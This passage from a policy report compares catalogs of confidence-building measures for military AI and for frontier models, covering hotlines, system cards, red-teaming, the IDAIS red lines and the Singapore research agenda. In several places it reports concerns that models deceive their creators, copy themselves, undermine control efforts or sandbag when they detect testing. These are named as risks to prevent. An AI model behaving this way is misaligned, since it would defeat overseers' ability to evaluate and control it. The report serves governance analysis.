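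The main weakness of the cards is that outsiders cannot check them. Many describe the base model, before the further training that usually makes it safer, but the public can use only the later version, so third parties cannot reproduce the results. This matters more among rivals, since a state or company may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do. A smaller problem is that many cards are posted on websites for programmers, in language that policymakers find hard to follow.

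Provenance tools and watermarks mark content as AI-made so that a government can tell a fabricated video of a foreign leader from a real one. But paraphrasing removes text watermarks, compressing a file removes some image watermarks, and a forger can add a watermark to authentic material. States can still commit, even unilaterally, to marking what they produce in diplomatic and security work.

Under the unlisted proposal, governments would share how they make sure AI systems are safe. They could publish their basic tests, their minimum performance standards, or the steps for buying and approving a system. A more cautious government could instead name the officials who must approve worrying capabilities, or define which capabilities need the extra approval. The authors think the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, number 3000.09, makes progress here, although it does not satisfy all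 advocates. This proposal is the closest in the proceedings to the military catalogs' testing measures, and as with those measures, rivals cannot check compliance.

### Exercises and shared datasets

In collaborative red-teaming, people from several organizations test a model together. They mostly look for what the model can do, which takes little knowledge of machine learning, so officials could join and learn about the risks directly. The exercise would also support system cards, because participants would depend less on the developer's account of the model.

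One example was a public test of models from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies at the American hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. The other was Locked Shields, a yearly cyber exercise run by NATO's cyber defense center, which drew over 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. Neither is evidence that rivals would let each other test their models. Shoker and colleagues admit that even simulations can be difficult to organize where trust is low.

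In a table-top exercise, participants talk through an imagined crisis, learn about each other's emergency procedures, and may discover dangers nobody had considered. Rivals could hold such exercises in Track II talks. The authors also suggest that UNIDIR could run a red-teaming exercise connected to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which would bring frontier models into a military forum.

The last measure concerns refusals, in which a model declines a request because the answer could do harm. Companies would share collections of such requests, including some about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and test their models against the same set. Small developers that cannot afford many outside experts would benefit most.

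American arms export rules restrict companies from sharing certain technical information with foreigners, so many companies test their models only on information that the rules do not control. The method also covers only known dangers, so it would not help with a harmful compound that a model discovers by itself. The authors recommend starting early, while the datasets contain only public information, even if some of it is hard to find.

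### What the workshop left out

Shoker and colleagues chose to exclude cyber risks. They thought the subject deserved its own forum because lawyers and UN experts had already done so much work on how states should behave in cyberspace. Frontier models have since become good at cyber attacks, which later catalogs have treated as the most urgent risk.

The list also doesn't limit weapons or cover nuclear command. The authors mention past false alarms that almost led to nuclear war, but none of their measures would keep AI out of launch decisions or autonomous vessels out of disputed waters. They expected states to refuse limits on their own capabilities unless they were guaranteed that their adversaries would accept the same limits.

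The frontier-model catalogs discuss verification at length without proposing a particular measure. American export controls restrict the supply of advanced chips to China and Russia, but more efficient algorithms and openly available models mean that controlling hardware will probably not prevent misuse. Denying a state new technology also doesn't change how it uses the technology it already has.

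The participants also did not find a good reason for the most important states to take part. Two of the working groups independently brought up an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, a comparison the authors call potentially problematic. States that accepted monitoring would first gain access to AI testing facilities, and later to data and subsidies. The United States and China already have plenty of data, so this offer might not persuade them.

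### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese experts took part directly in the next group of catalogs. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), scientists and governance experts agree on a joint statement and sign it as individuals. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) counts five meetings since October 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell started the series with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who both work at Tsinghua in Beijing. Company staff sign too, including, in 2025, a researcher at Anthropic and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun.

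Scientists were well placed to start. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, while their governments have cooperated much less on AI.

The dialogues' main addition is the red line. In the 2023 proceedings, a red line was an act by one state that another would not tolerate, and a hotline could help clarify where those lines were. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the March 2024 Beijing meeting, uses the term for things that no AI system should do. According to the organizers' summary in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signatories would prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators,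 help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyber attacks.

Such lines are hard to check. Foreign observers can measure how close an autonomous ship comes to their own ships, but they cannot watch a model inside another country's data center. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from IDAIS's meeting in Venice, proposed three steps that would make checking possible.

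1. Each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would work together on a register of models, incident reports, agreed warning signs and a global contingency plan.
2. Developers would show their own country's authority that a model will not cross the red lines. Models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. Above it, the developer would submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis meant to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would have access to the company's staff, systems and records.
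3. Governments and philanthropists would pay for research into verification. Its methods would first let states check a developer's evaluation results and might later let them check claims by other states, through audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips.

The second step addresses the chief weakness of system cards, because someone other than the developer would examine the claims. It also goes further than a CBM usually does, because the signatories suggest that states could enforce global standards by making access to their markets depend on compliance.

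By the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, the signatories were more worried, and stated that some existing AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. According to IDAIS's summary, they called for mandatory safety evaluations and red-teaming, monitoring before and after release, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines" with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. A separate appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asks governments for an international agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Red lines in this form are closer to arms control than to the voluntary steps of 2023.

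The London meeting of April 2026 turned to attacks by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. In the statement, which Tsinghua University (2026) published in Chinese and English, the signatories warn that people with very few resources will gain some of the cyber attack capabilities of states within a year. They expect biological misuse to follow more slowly. They say that leading AI jurisdictions, the United States and China in particular, have a special responsibility to coordinate, and they recommend, among other things, that:

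- each leading jurisdiction build its own capacity to evaluate frontier models for cyber attack capabilities and for help with biological misuse;
- governments and developers jointly set thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, under a legal compact and not only voluntary promises;
- developers give vetted defenders early access, so that they can repair vulnerabilities before a model becomes widely available;
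- governments and industry share signs of AI-enabled attacks, including across jurisdictions.

The statement thus covers the field that the 2023 workshop set aside, and it narrows what to report. Signs of a cyber attack are easier to define than an "incident" of any kind. The focus on common enemies also gives rivals a reason to cooperate even if they do not trust each other.

But it does less to stop states from misreading one another, which was the original purpose of CBMs. A government whose power grid fails may blame a rival state for what a criminal group did with a commercial model. The signatories do not discuss this danger, and they propose no hotline.

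*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) imagines a first stage of US–China cooperation in which the two heads of state declare that neither country will be the first to use AI-driven cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals, financial systems and election networks. The declaration is modeled on the 2024 understanding between the two countries on human control of nuclear weapons. The paper presents the whole sequence of stages as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

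### Shared evaluations in Singapore and Shanghai

Singapore's government has organized two conferences on priorities for AI safety research. Euronews (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sent representatives to the first, and that participants came from the United States and China. Employees of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and American companies contributed to the second, in May 2026, in a personal capacity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the results of the second conference.

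The document is a research agenda, and its contributors stress that it is not a policy document. It belongs among the catalogs because it identifies "areas of mutual interest", work that competing companies and states could share with little disadvantage to themselves. These areas include thresholds for unacceptable risk, some evaluations and verification methods, and incident reports. The contributors compare this to how Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards.

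The contributors value evaluations but have less confidence in them than participants in the 2023 workshop did. Laboratory results often don't match real-world performance. They can also depend heavily on the test setup, such as which tools and how much memory the model is given, so Casper and Mindermann want evaluators to document the setup. Some models can now tell when they are being tested and may then perform below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A government that receives a reassuring result from a rival would therefore be unsure whether the rival reported it honestly and whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.

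Two of the proposals address the first doubt. Secure facilities would let outside evaluators examine a model without exposing it to theft. Hardware mechanisms could let a company or even a state prove that it is keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets. The second doubt is still a research problem, and the contributors call for evaluations that work even when a model can detect that it is being tested.

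China has supported a more ambitious form of sharing. In July 2025, the World AI Conference in Shanghai released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. Concordia AI, an organization that follows AI safety in China, reports in its *Special Edition* (2025) that these include emergency response, a global framework for sharing threat information, and shared safety-testing platforms whose results countries would mutually recognize. Mutual recognition would go well beyond the exchange of datasets proposed in 2023, since one country would accept another's test in place of its own. Concordia AI cautions that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that no agency has publicly taken charge of it.

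Countries can recognize each other's tests only if they test for similar things. In May 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* found that Chinese evaluations paid less attention to capabilities that matter for national security and more to the control of politically sensitive content. Research in China has since moved closer to Western practice. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework that covers cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, and deception by AI systems, along with a technical report that evaluated 18 leading models against the framework's warning levels. However, the framework is guidance for developers and does not show that Chinese regulators have changed their requirements.

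### A hotline that includes developers

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* argues that AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments and international organizations can respond. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software. The 2023 workshop had identified the same problem for governments, whose officials may struggle to reassure another country if they do not know what capabilities exist within their own borders. An official who answered a hotline call about a model might need to reach the company that built it before being able to say anything useful.

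A hotline that included developers would address this, but the founding catalog does not work out the idea. Shoker and colleagues describe hotlines as links between competing states. Companies come in only through general remarks that either they or governments can carry out the measures, and that many measures will need a wider group of participants because most developers are private. These remarks suggest a place for developers but leave open whether they would join the call, advise the officials who make it, or only report to their own government beforehand. Shoker and colleagues also do not say who could permit a company to tell a foreign government about a flaw in its model.

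Under the Venice proposals, incident reports would go to each country's own authority, and the authorities would coordinate their response through a common plan. This would keep companies out of direct contact with foreign governments but would add a step in an emergency. The London signatories would welcome direct contact between developers and international bodies such as Interpol, but to catch malicious users, not to calm a crisis between states. Neither the Venice nor the London statement includes a hotline.

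Industry representatives have at least joined talks on the subject. In July 2025, Concordia AI and research centers from the United States, Britain and China held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Washington announced an incident channel in September 2026, so both governments now face the practical question of what role developers should have.

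## How to compare the catalogs measure by measure

Both kinds of catalog mention hotlines, incidents and testing, which makes them look more alike than they are. Comparing the actions each measure calls for, rather than the names, shows how far the catalogs overlap.

Other authors have sorted AI measures by theme. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) draws on both catalogs and separates measures that deal with software faults, such as system cards, from those that deal with relations between states, such as hotlines. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) separates capability-based measures, such as data exchanges, from behavior-based ones, such as dialogues. These schemes help in choosing among measures, but two measures in the same group can still require different things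 of different people. A closer model for this comparison is *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025), which goes through the cyber measures of several international organizations one at a time and records what states have done about each.

### The six fields

A reader can break any measure into six fields. The Helsinki rule of 1975 on military exercises fills in all of them:

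- Who acts: the state that holds the exercise.
- What object the measure covers: large military maneuvers in Europe.
- What triggers it: a planned exercise that passes the threshold of 25,000 troops, with notice due 21 days ahead.
- What the actor discloses: the purpose of the exercise, the states taking part, the type and strength of their forces, the area and the dates.
- Who receives it: all the other participating states, through diplomatic channels.
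- How an outsider could tell: the notice either arrives or does not, and an exercise of that size is hard to hide.

The last field is the hardest to fill in for AI. An article in Lawfare points out that knowing a state has the technology does not reveal how it intends to use it, which makes lying easier. It therefore helps to ask separately whether someone carried out the measure and whether the information was true.

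The comparison itself takes five steps.

1. List the measures under the names their authors gave them.
2. Fill in the six fields from the text. Where the authors leave a field open, write that down and do not guess.
3. Look for pairs in which the recipient would learn the same kind of thing in the same kind of situation. These have the same function, even if different people act or the AI is of a different kind. Use each measure in only one pair.
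4. Among the rest, pick out measures that share a key word with something in the other catalog but impose a different duty.
5. Mark what remains as having no counterpart.

A second person should ideally repeat the exercise without seeing the first set of answers.

### The 20 measures compared

The table applies these steps to the 13 measures in the CNAS catalog (M, for military) and the seven that Shoker and colleagues list (F, for frontier). The coding is this report's own, and another reader could reasonably code some rows differently. The letters A, B and C mark the pairs of measures that have the same function.

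| Measure | Who acts | Object | Trigger | What they disclose | Recipient | How an outsider could tell | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M: Autonomous incidents agreement | Armed forces | Autonomous craft near foreign forces | A deployment or encounter | Expected behavior; whether an act was intended | Rival forces | Watch the craft; use the line | Same function (A) |
| F: Crisis hotlines | Governments | Crises in which AI may have played a part | An alarming event | Who or what caused it; red lines | Rival government | See whether anyone answers | Same function (A) |
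| M: Track II dialogues | Outside experts | Military AI | None given | How each side thinks | The other side's experts | Ask participants | Same function (B) |
| F: Table-top exercises | Governments, outside experts | Imagined AI crises | None given | How each side would respond | Participants | Ask participants | Same function (B) |
| M: Shared civilian safety research | Civilian scientists | AI safety in general | None given | Methods and findings | Partner scientists | Read published results | Same function (C) |
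| F: Dataset and evaluation sharing | Companies | Harmful requests to models | None given | Requests to refuse; tests of refusal | Other companies | Recipients can run the tests | Same function (C) |
| M: Public signaling on testing | National leaders | Military AI | None given | That strict testing matters | Public, other states | Read the statement; practice stays hidden | Same word: testing |
| M: Transparency about testing | Defense ministries | Military AI | None given | Test procedures | Public, other states | Read the procedures; use stays hidden | Same word: transparency |
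| M: International testing standards | States | Military AI | None given | What counts as good testing | Participating states | Read the standard; compliance stays hidden | Same word: testing |
| M: Marking autonomous systems | Armed forces | Autonomous craft | A deployment | Degree of autonomy | Nearby forces | See the mark, though it may be false | Same word: mark |
| F: Incident sharing | Companies, governments | Models | An "incident", undefined | Dangerous behavior or misuse | Other participants | See the reports, but not what is missing | Same word: incident |
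| F: System cards | Companies | A model | None given | Uses, limits, test results | Public | Read the card; results are hard to check | Same word: transparency |
| F: Provenance and watermarks | Companies, governments | AI-made content | Making the content | That AI made or altered it | Anyone who checks | Run a detector, though marks can fail | Same word: mark |
| F: Collaborative red-teaming | Companies, governments | A model | None given | Capabilities and weaknesses | Participants | Ask participants | Same word: testing |
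| M: Promoting norms | One state | Military AI | None given | Its principles | Public, other states | Read them and compare with conduct | No counterpart |
| M: Military-to-military dialogues | Armed forces | Military AI | A deployment or a worry | Expected behavior, plans | The other side's officers | Only the two sides know | No counterpart |
| M: Code of conduct | States | Military AI | None given | Shared principles | Signatories, public | Read the text; compliance varies | No counterpart |
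| M: Off-limits areas | Armed forces | Autonomous craft | Approaching an agreed area | The agreed boundary | Rival forces | Watch the area | No counterpart |
| M: Human control of nuclear launch | Nuclear states | Launch decisions | Any such decision | The commitment | Other nuclear states | No reliable way | No counterpart |
| M: Ban on uninhabited launch platforms | Nuclear states | Crewless craft with nuclear arms | Arming such a craft | The commitment | Other nuclear states | The craft may be visible, its payload not | No counterpart |

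Eleven of the 20 measures, including system cards and published test procedures, have no date or event that makes them due. Until someone adds one, there is no way to judge whether a party is late, as there was under the Helsinki rule when a state gave only ten days' notice of a planned exercise.

Pair A depends on one optional part of the incidents agreement, a hotline for incidents in progress. Military-to-military dialogues would match the crisis hotlines almost as well, and using them instead would not change the number of matches. In pair B, experts learn how the other side thinks without committing their governments to anything. Pair C is the weakest match because research on AI safety covers far more than the requests a model should refuse, but both measures give the recipient knowledge for making AI safer.

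Two other pairs of measures nearly match. A ministry that is open about testing publishes its test methods but keeps the system's capabilities secret, while a company's system card reports the test results. A light on a drone shows the crew of a nearby ship how much the drone can do without a human, while a watermark shows that AI made a picture.

All six measures without a counterpart are military. Three of them restrict where forces may send autonomous craft or how they may use AI with nuclear weapons.

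### Two kinds of hotline

The table counts the hotlines in the two catalogs as a match because both connect governments in a military crisis. People create a false match when they also use "hotline" for a line for reporting a model's behavior. Shoker and colleagues put such reports under incident sharing.

Miotto gives the example of an AI-guided drone that strays into a rival's airspace because its navigation software fails. The object of the measure is the drone, and the trigger is the border crossing. The armed forces that sent the drone must call the rival's officers or leaders and disclose that nobody ordered the crossing. The rival knows whether it received the call and can watch whether the drone turns back.

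European states already have a general rule for such cases in the Vienna Document 2011, a later version of the 1999 agreement. As Miotto explains, a state whose forces are involved in a hazardous military incident should inform the others, and any affected state can ask for clarification. Each state has a contact point for this purpose.

Suppose a company discovers during testing that its new model can design a biochemical agent, which Shoker and colleagues mention as a possible incident. The company has to be the one to act, because at first nobody else knows. The object is the model, and the trigger is a test result. The company discloses a technical finding, and the recipients are other developers, a government or a trusted third party, who can check other models for the same ability. If the company says nothing, outsiders cannot tell that it found anything.

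The two cases differ in all six fields. The drone call has to arrive within minutes because the rival may be deciding whether to shoot. The report about the model can take longer, but its reader needs technical knowledge that a duty officer on a military line probably lacks.

The word "incident" adds to the confusion. When Shoker and colleagues discuss incident sharing, they cite the military catalog's autonomous incidents agreement and the 2017 collision of the American destroyer *John S. McCain*, in which ten sailors died after new touchscreen controls confused the crew. Both examples concern military craft, but the database the participants proposed would collect incidents that foundation models cause.

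### Two kinds of testing

Suppose an air force wants to use a general-purpose model to summarize surveillance data. Shoker and colleagues warn that such a model can introduce errors that affect a military response, and that plausible falsehoods are hard to spot under pressure. The air force therefore tests whether the summaries are reliable.

Military testers do this work, and they test the whole system in its intended use. The Pentagon's principle of reliability, which Horowitz and Scharre reprint, calls for testing within "explicit, well-defined uses". A plan to field the system usually triggers the testing. The ministry would publish its procedures, but outsiders could not tell whether the testers had followed them.

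The model's developer also has to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The developer and invited outsiders test the model itself, regardless of what anyone later uses it for. The end of training is a natural trigger for this testing. In collaborative red-teaming, the participants see the model's capabilities and weaknesses for themselves, but everyone else has to rely on their account.

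A model can pass either test and fail the other. It might summarize every surveillance report correctly but also explain how to make a nerve agent, or refuse all dangerous requests but invent a missile battery in a summary. A high score can also be a bad sign. An air force wants its system to perform well, but a developer has reason to worry if its model performs well on questions about building weapons. A government that receives good test results from a rival therefore needs to know what the tests measured.

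### Counting the overlap

The two lists have 20 entries. Three pairs have the same function, so the lists contain 17 different functions. The overlap is the number of matches divided by that total, a ratio that statisticians call the Jaccard index:

matches ÷ (13 + 7 − matches) = 3 ÷ 17, or about 18%

This ratio cannot reach 100% for lists of unequal length. Even if all seven frontier measures had a match among the 13 military ones, it would be 7 ÷ 13, or about 54%. The three matches make up 43% of the frontier list but 23% of the military one.

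Under a strict rule, two measures match only if they have the same actor, object and function. Shared research and dataset sharing then no longer match, because scientists carry out the research and companies share the datasets. Track II dialogues and table-top exercises can involve the same experts, but they cover different kinds of AI. The hotlines still match if the object is a military crisis in which the machine's role is unclear. If the object is the kind of AI, not even the hotlines match, because an autonomous ship and a general-purpose model are different objects.

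A loose rule would count any two measures with the same broad aim as a match. It would add the two near misses, pairing published test procedures with system cards, and markings with watermarks.

| Rule | Matches | Calculation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same actor and object (object = kind of AI) | 0 | 0 ÷ 20 | 0% |
| Same actor and object (object = military crisis) | 1 | 1 ÷ 19 | 5% |
| Same function | 3 | 3 ÷ 17 | 18% |
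| Same broad aim | 5 | 5 ÷ 15 | 33% |

The same 20 measures can thus overlap by a third or not at all, so the percentage means little without the rule behind it.

Changing the list itself has a smaller effect. In their abstract, Shoker and colleagues combine red-teaming and table-top exercises, for a total of six measures, which gives 3 ÷ 16, or 19%. Their unlisted proposal that governments share policies and procedures has the same function as publishing military test procedures. Including it gives 4 ÷ 17, or 24%. This pair also passes the strict test, because governments would carry out both measures and both cover AI systems that governments approve for use.

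The strict rule is becoming harder to apply. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that defense contractors have partnered with AI companies to build military applications on frontier models. When a weapon system contains such a model, one coder may record the weapon as the object and another may record the model.

### How such comparisons go wrong

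Counting headings instead of duties is a common mistake. Horowitz and Scharre give testing three headings, but they put rules of behavior, notice of deployments, consultation and a possible hotline under the single heading of the incidents agreement. Without any change to the proposals themselves, merging the three testing measures would shorten the military list to 11 and raise the functional overlap to 20%, while splitting the incidents agreement into its four parts would lengthen the list to 16 and lower the overlap to 15%. Splitting measures very finely also causes a problem, because some are of little use on their own, as Pleil found for cyber security.

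Treating proposals and agreed texts as equal is also a mistake. Both lists in the table are proposals, which no government has to accept. Romansky counts at least eight initiatives on military AI and autonomous weapons that had produced official texts by 2024, and the backing for those texts varies widely. A committee of the UN General Assembly passed its resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, while 15 Caribbean states issued a regional declaration. If a coder added the ten measures of the American-led political declaration to the military list and found no new matches, the overlap would fall to 3 ÷ 27, or 11%. That figure would give a proposal from two researchers the same weight as a commitment by dozens of governments.

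A state can agree to a measure without carrying it out. Pleil distinguishes formulating a measure from implementing it, and divides implementation into explicit and implicit steps. Naming a contact point because a measure calls for one is an explicit step. Writing a cyber security strategy for domestic reasons is an implicit step that may serve the same purpose, but counting all such steps would exaggerate what the measures have achieved. A fuller table would therefore need another column recording whether each measure is proposed, agreed or in use.

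Finally, a measure missing from one catalog was not necessarily rejected. The military catalog has no measure on biological weapons, but Horowitz and Scharre name AI's links with biosecurity and cyber security as areas that need more work. They call arms control worth exploring but beyond the scope of their paper. Shoker and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive. Their seven measures do not include a code of conduct, but their conclusion describes an international code for state behavior as increasingly urgent. They also suggest that governments could incorporate the seven measures into existing commitments such as the political declaration on military AI. "No counterpart" in the table therefore means only that the other list has no such entry. Showing that a government or a group of experts rejected a measure requires a statement or a vote against it.

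## Why the catalogs developed separately

Authors who drew on the same Cold War precedents still wrote separate lists, for at least five plausible reasons. They may have written at different times, worked under different mandates, dealt with different owners, feared different events or faced different kinds of secrecy. More than one of these explanations can be true. For each, the table lists what the record should contain if it is right and what would count against it.

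| Explanation | What the record should contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The first military list predates popular language models, and later lists cover both kinds of AI | Lists stay separate after 2023 |
| Mandate | Official texts divided civilian from military AI before the authors wrote | The texts came later, or the authors were free to ignore them |
| Ownership | States act in military measures and companies in frontier ones, and the lists overlap where governments act in both | Company measures have military counterparts as often as government ones |
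| Feared events | Each list addresses harms that the other leaves out | Both address the same harms |
| Secrecy | Different secrets lead authors to propose different disclosures | Both lists protect the same things in the same way |

### Timing

Horowitz and Scharre published their catalog in January 2021, 22 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their examples are AI systems from that period: experimental dogfighting software, self-driving cars, facial recognition, and programs that play StarCraft, poker and go. They expected military use of AI to be limited and incremental in the near term.

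They understood that AI has many uses, and compared it to computers and the internal combustion engine. At a panel discussion two months later, recorded in CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Horowitz doubted that formal arms control would suit such a technology, since "it's not like we had arms control for electricity." But there was not yet a single product that a student, a bank and an intelligence officer could all use. The 2021 report describes the general problem with an example from around 1900, when governments correctly foresaw dangers from poison gas and air-delivered weapons but often wrote rules that did not suit the forms these weapons later took.

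Timing explains why the first list contains nothing on language models, but not why most lists were still separate five years later, after those models had become famous. The two subjects have come somewhat closer. Puscas covered both military AI and frontier models in 2024, and Palayer and Bruun describe how the international debate on military AI, which had mostly concerned autonomous weapons for a decade, began to widen in 2023 to include targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. Language models are more useful for this kind of work than for steering a drone. But the *Political Declaration* of November 2023 and the REAIM document of February 2026 still deal only with military AI, and the IDAIS statements concentrate on developers and their regulators.

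### Mandate

Four official texts from 2024, including two UN General Assembly resolutions, separate civilian from military AI. Resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, applies to systems "in the non-military domain". The Assembly adopted it without a vote on March 21. Resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*, covers military AI and explicitly excludes civilian AI. It passed on December 24 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions.

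UN diplomats handled the first resolution as a follow-up to conferences on economic and social development, and the second under "general and complete disarmament". Yet both texts list the same 11 stages in the life of an AI system, in the same order, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". Handling military AI separately makes sense for a missile's guidance software, which is military from the start. It works badly for a general-purpose model, because the developer designs, trains and tests the model before anyone knows who all the buyers will be.

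Resolution 78/265 also contains several ideas from the frontier catalogs. It encourages states to promote testing before deployment, watermarks, and ways for users and outsiders to report misuse and incidents. But its purpose is sustainable development, and it does not present these steps as ways to keep governments from misreading one another. The United States was a sponsor, and its ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, hoped the talks would be a model for later ones on peace and security and military AI, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). So at least one sponsor expected to take up military AI later, in another forum.

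Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a company. Recital 24 gives three reasons: national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states, defense policy has its own place in the EU treaties, and public international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. The recital also addresses systems that move between exempt and non-exempt uses.

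| How people sell and use the system | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| For military purposes only | Exempt |
| For military purposes, but someone also uses it for civilian ones, even temporarily | Covered, and whoever uses it for civilian purposes must make sure it complies |
| For both purposes from the start | Covered, and the provider must make sure it complies, though armed forces remain free to use it |
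| For civilian purposes, but armed forces also use it | The military use is exempt |

According to the European Commission, the Act also places duties on providers of general-purpose models. A company that sells the same model to banks and to an army would therefore have obligations to European regulators, but the army's use of the model would be exempt.

The AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius excludes matters of national defense. Parties also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law. According to the European Commission (2025), the defense exclusion follows from the Council's Statute. The drafters were therefore applying an old limit on the organization, so the exclusion is little evidence of how they viewed military AI.

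All four texts came too late to have caused the original split, since both founding catalogs had appeared by August 2023. The only relevant mandate that is old enough is that of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, held since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Shoker and colleagues, who wrote the frontier list, directly support the mandate explanation for their list. They say foundation models need their own CBMs partly because the talks focus on weapons, which leaves out generative AI.

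A diplomatic mandate explains little about the military list, because Horowitz and Scharre wrote for a think tank and did not have to follow one. They covered early warning, nuclear launch and test procedures for all military AI, which go well beyond the weapons talks.

Mandates do help explain why the lists have stayed separate since. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* notes that the General Assembly first considered military AI in 2024, after several resolutions on peaceful uses. In Resolution 79/239, the Assembly then asked the Secretary-General to catalog existing and emerging proposals for norms. The resulting report, the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), contains such a catalog, but the resolution that called for it excludes civilian AI.

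More recent meetings have continued to treat military and non-military AI separately. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes a new UN forum on military uses. In November 2026 a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The United States and the European Union objected to the draft in a dispute over how large that role should be. A few days earlier, the weapons talks in Geneva had ended with an agreement to keep talking but no firm commitment to limits (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). A diplomat proposing one list for both kinds of AI would have trouble finding a UN meeting with the authority to discuss it.

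### Ownership

States own their weapons, while private companies own most frontier models, and a comparison of the 20 founding measures suggests that this difference helped keep the catalogs separate. None of the 13 military measures gives companies a role. Five of the seven frontier measures do, and the two exceptions, crisis hotlines and table-top exercises, each have a military counterpart with the same function. Of the five measures that involve companies, only the sharing of datasets and evaluations has a military counterpart, and that was the weakest match. The two lists therefore overlap most where governments or independent experts can act without a company. Seven measures are too few for a statistical test, but the pattern fits the ownership explanation.

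The catalogs probably differ because of how much control governments have over each product, not just who legally owns it. Companies also build missiles and drones, yet the military catalog gives defense contractors no duties. A ministry that orders a missile writes the specification, is often the only lawful customer at home and can decide who else may buy the weapon. In 2023, language model developers designed their own products and sold them to the public. A government that promised a rival to limit such a model would have needed the developer's consent or a new law.

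The line between public and private was also somewhat blurred. Shoker and colleagues cite a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer, partly to build a national language model. If a state owned such a model, that government alone would be responsible for several measures on the frontier list. The EU's AI Act draws a different line, because its military exemption depends on what a system is for and applies to public and private bodies alike.

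### Different feared events

Horowitz and Scharre focused their list on preventing unintended war, while the 2023 participants also feared human rights abuses and the spread of unconventional weapons. These additional fears explain some of the measures found only in the frontier catalog. For example, a collection of requests that a model should refuse can help stop someone from making a nerve agent, but it doesn't help when two drones meet at sea.

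Both groups feared misperception, but they partly had different causes in mind. Shoker and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about who authorized a decision from uncertainty about whether content is authentic. The first problem appears in the military catalog as the autonomous ship that opens fire without a clear order. The second is newer. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling soldiers to surrender. The proceedings also describe fakes that can hold a conversation, and series of fakes that a forger releases between real events to build a believable false history. Watermarks address this danger, and the 2021 list has no equivalent measure.

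Fears about loss of control differ in a similar way. The 2021 report discusses a battlefield that moves too fast for people, which some American writers call "hyperwar" and some Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity". Commanders would hand decisions to machines because they expected the enemy to do the same, and might then be unable to stop a small clash from growing. The IDAIS signatories worry instead about systems that escape human control by deceiving their developers or copying themselves.

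However, each community shared some of the other's fears. At the 2021 CNAS event, Helen Toner, then at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center in Washington, named two main risks of military competition. These were the pressure to fight at machine speed and proliferation, in which large countries develop weapons such as autonomous drones that then help smaller actors most. Participants in the 2023 workshop worried about a classic problem of military strategy that has little to do with language models: machine learning could make submarines too easy to find, which would weaken a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

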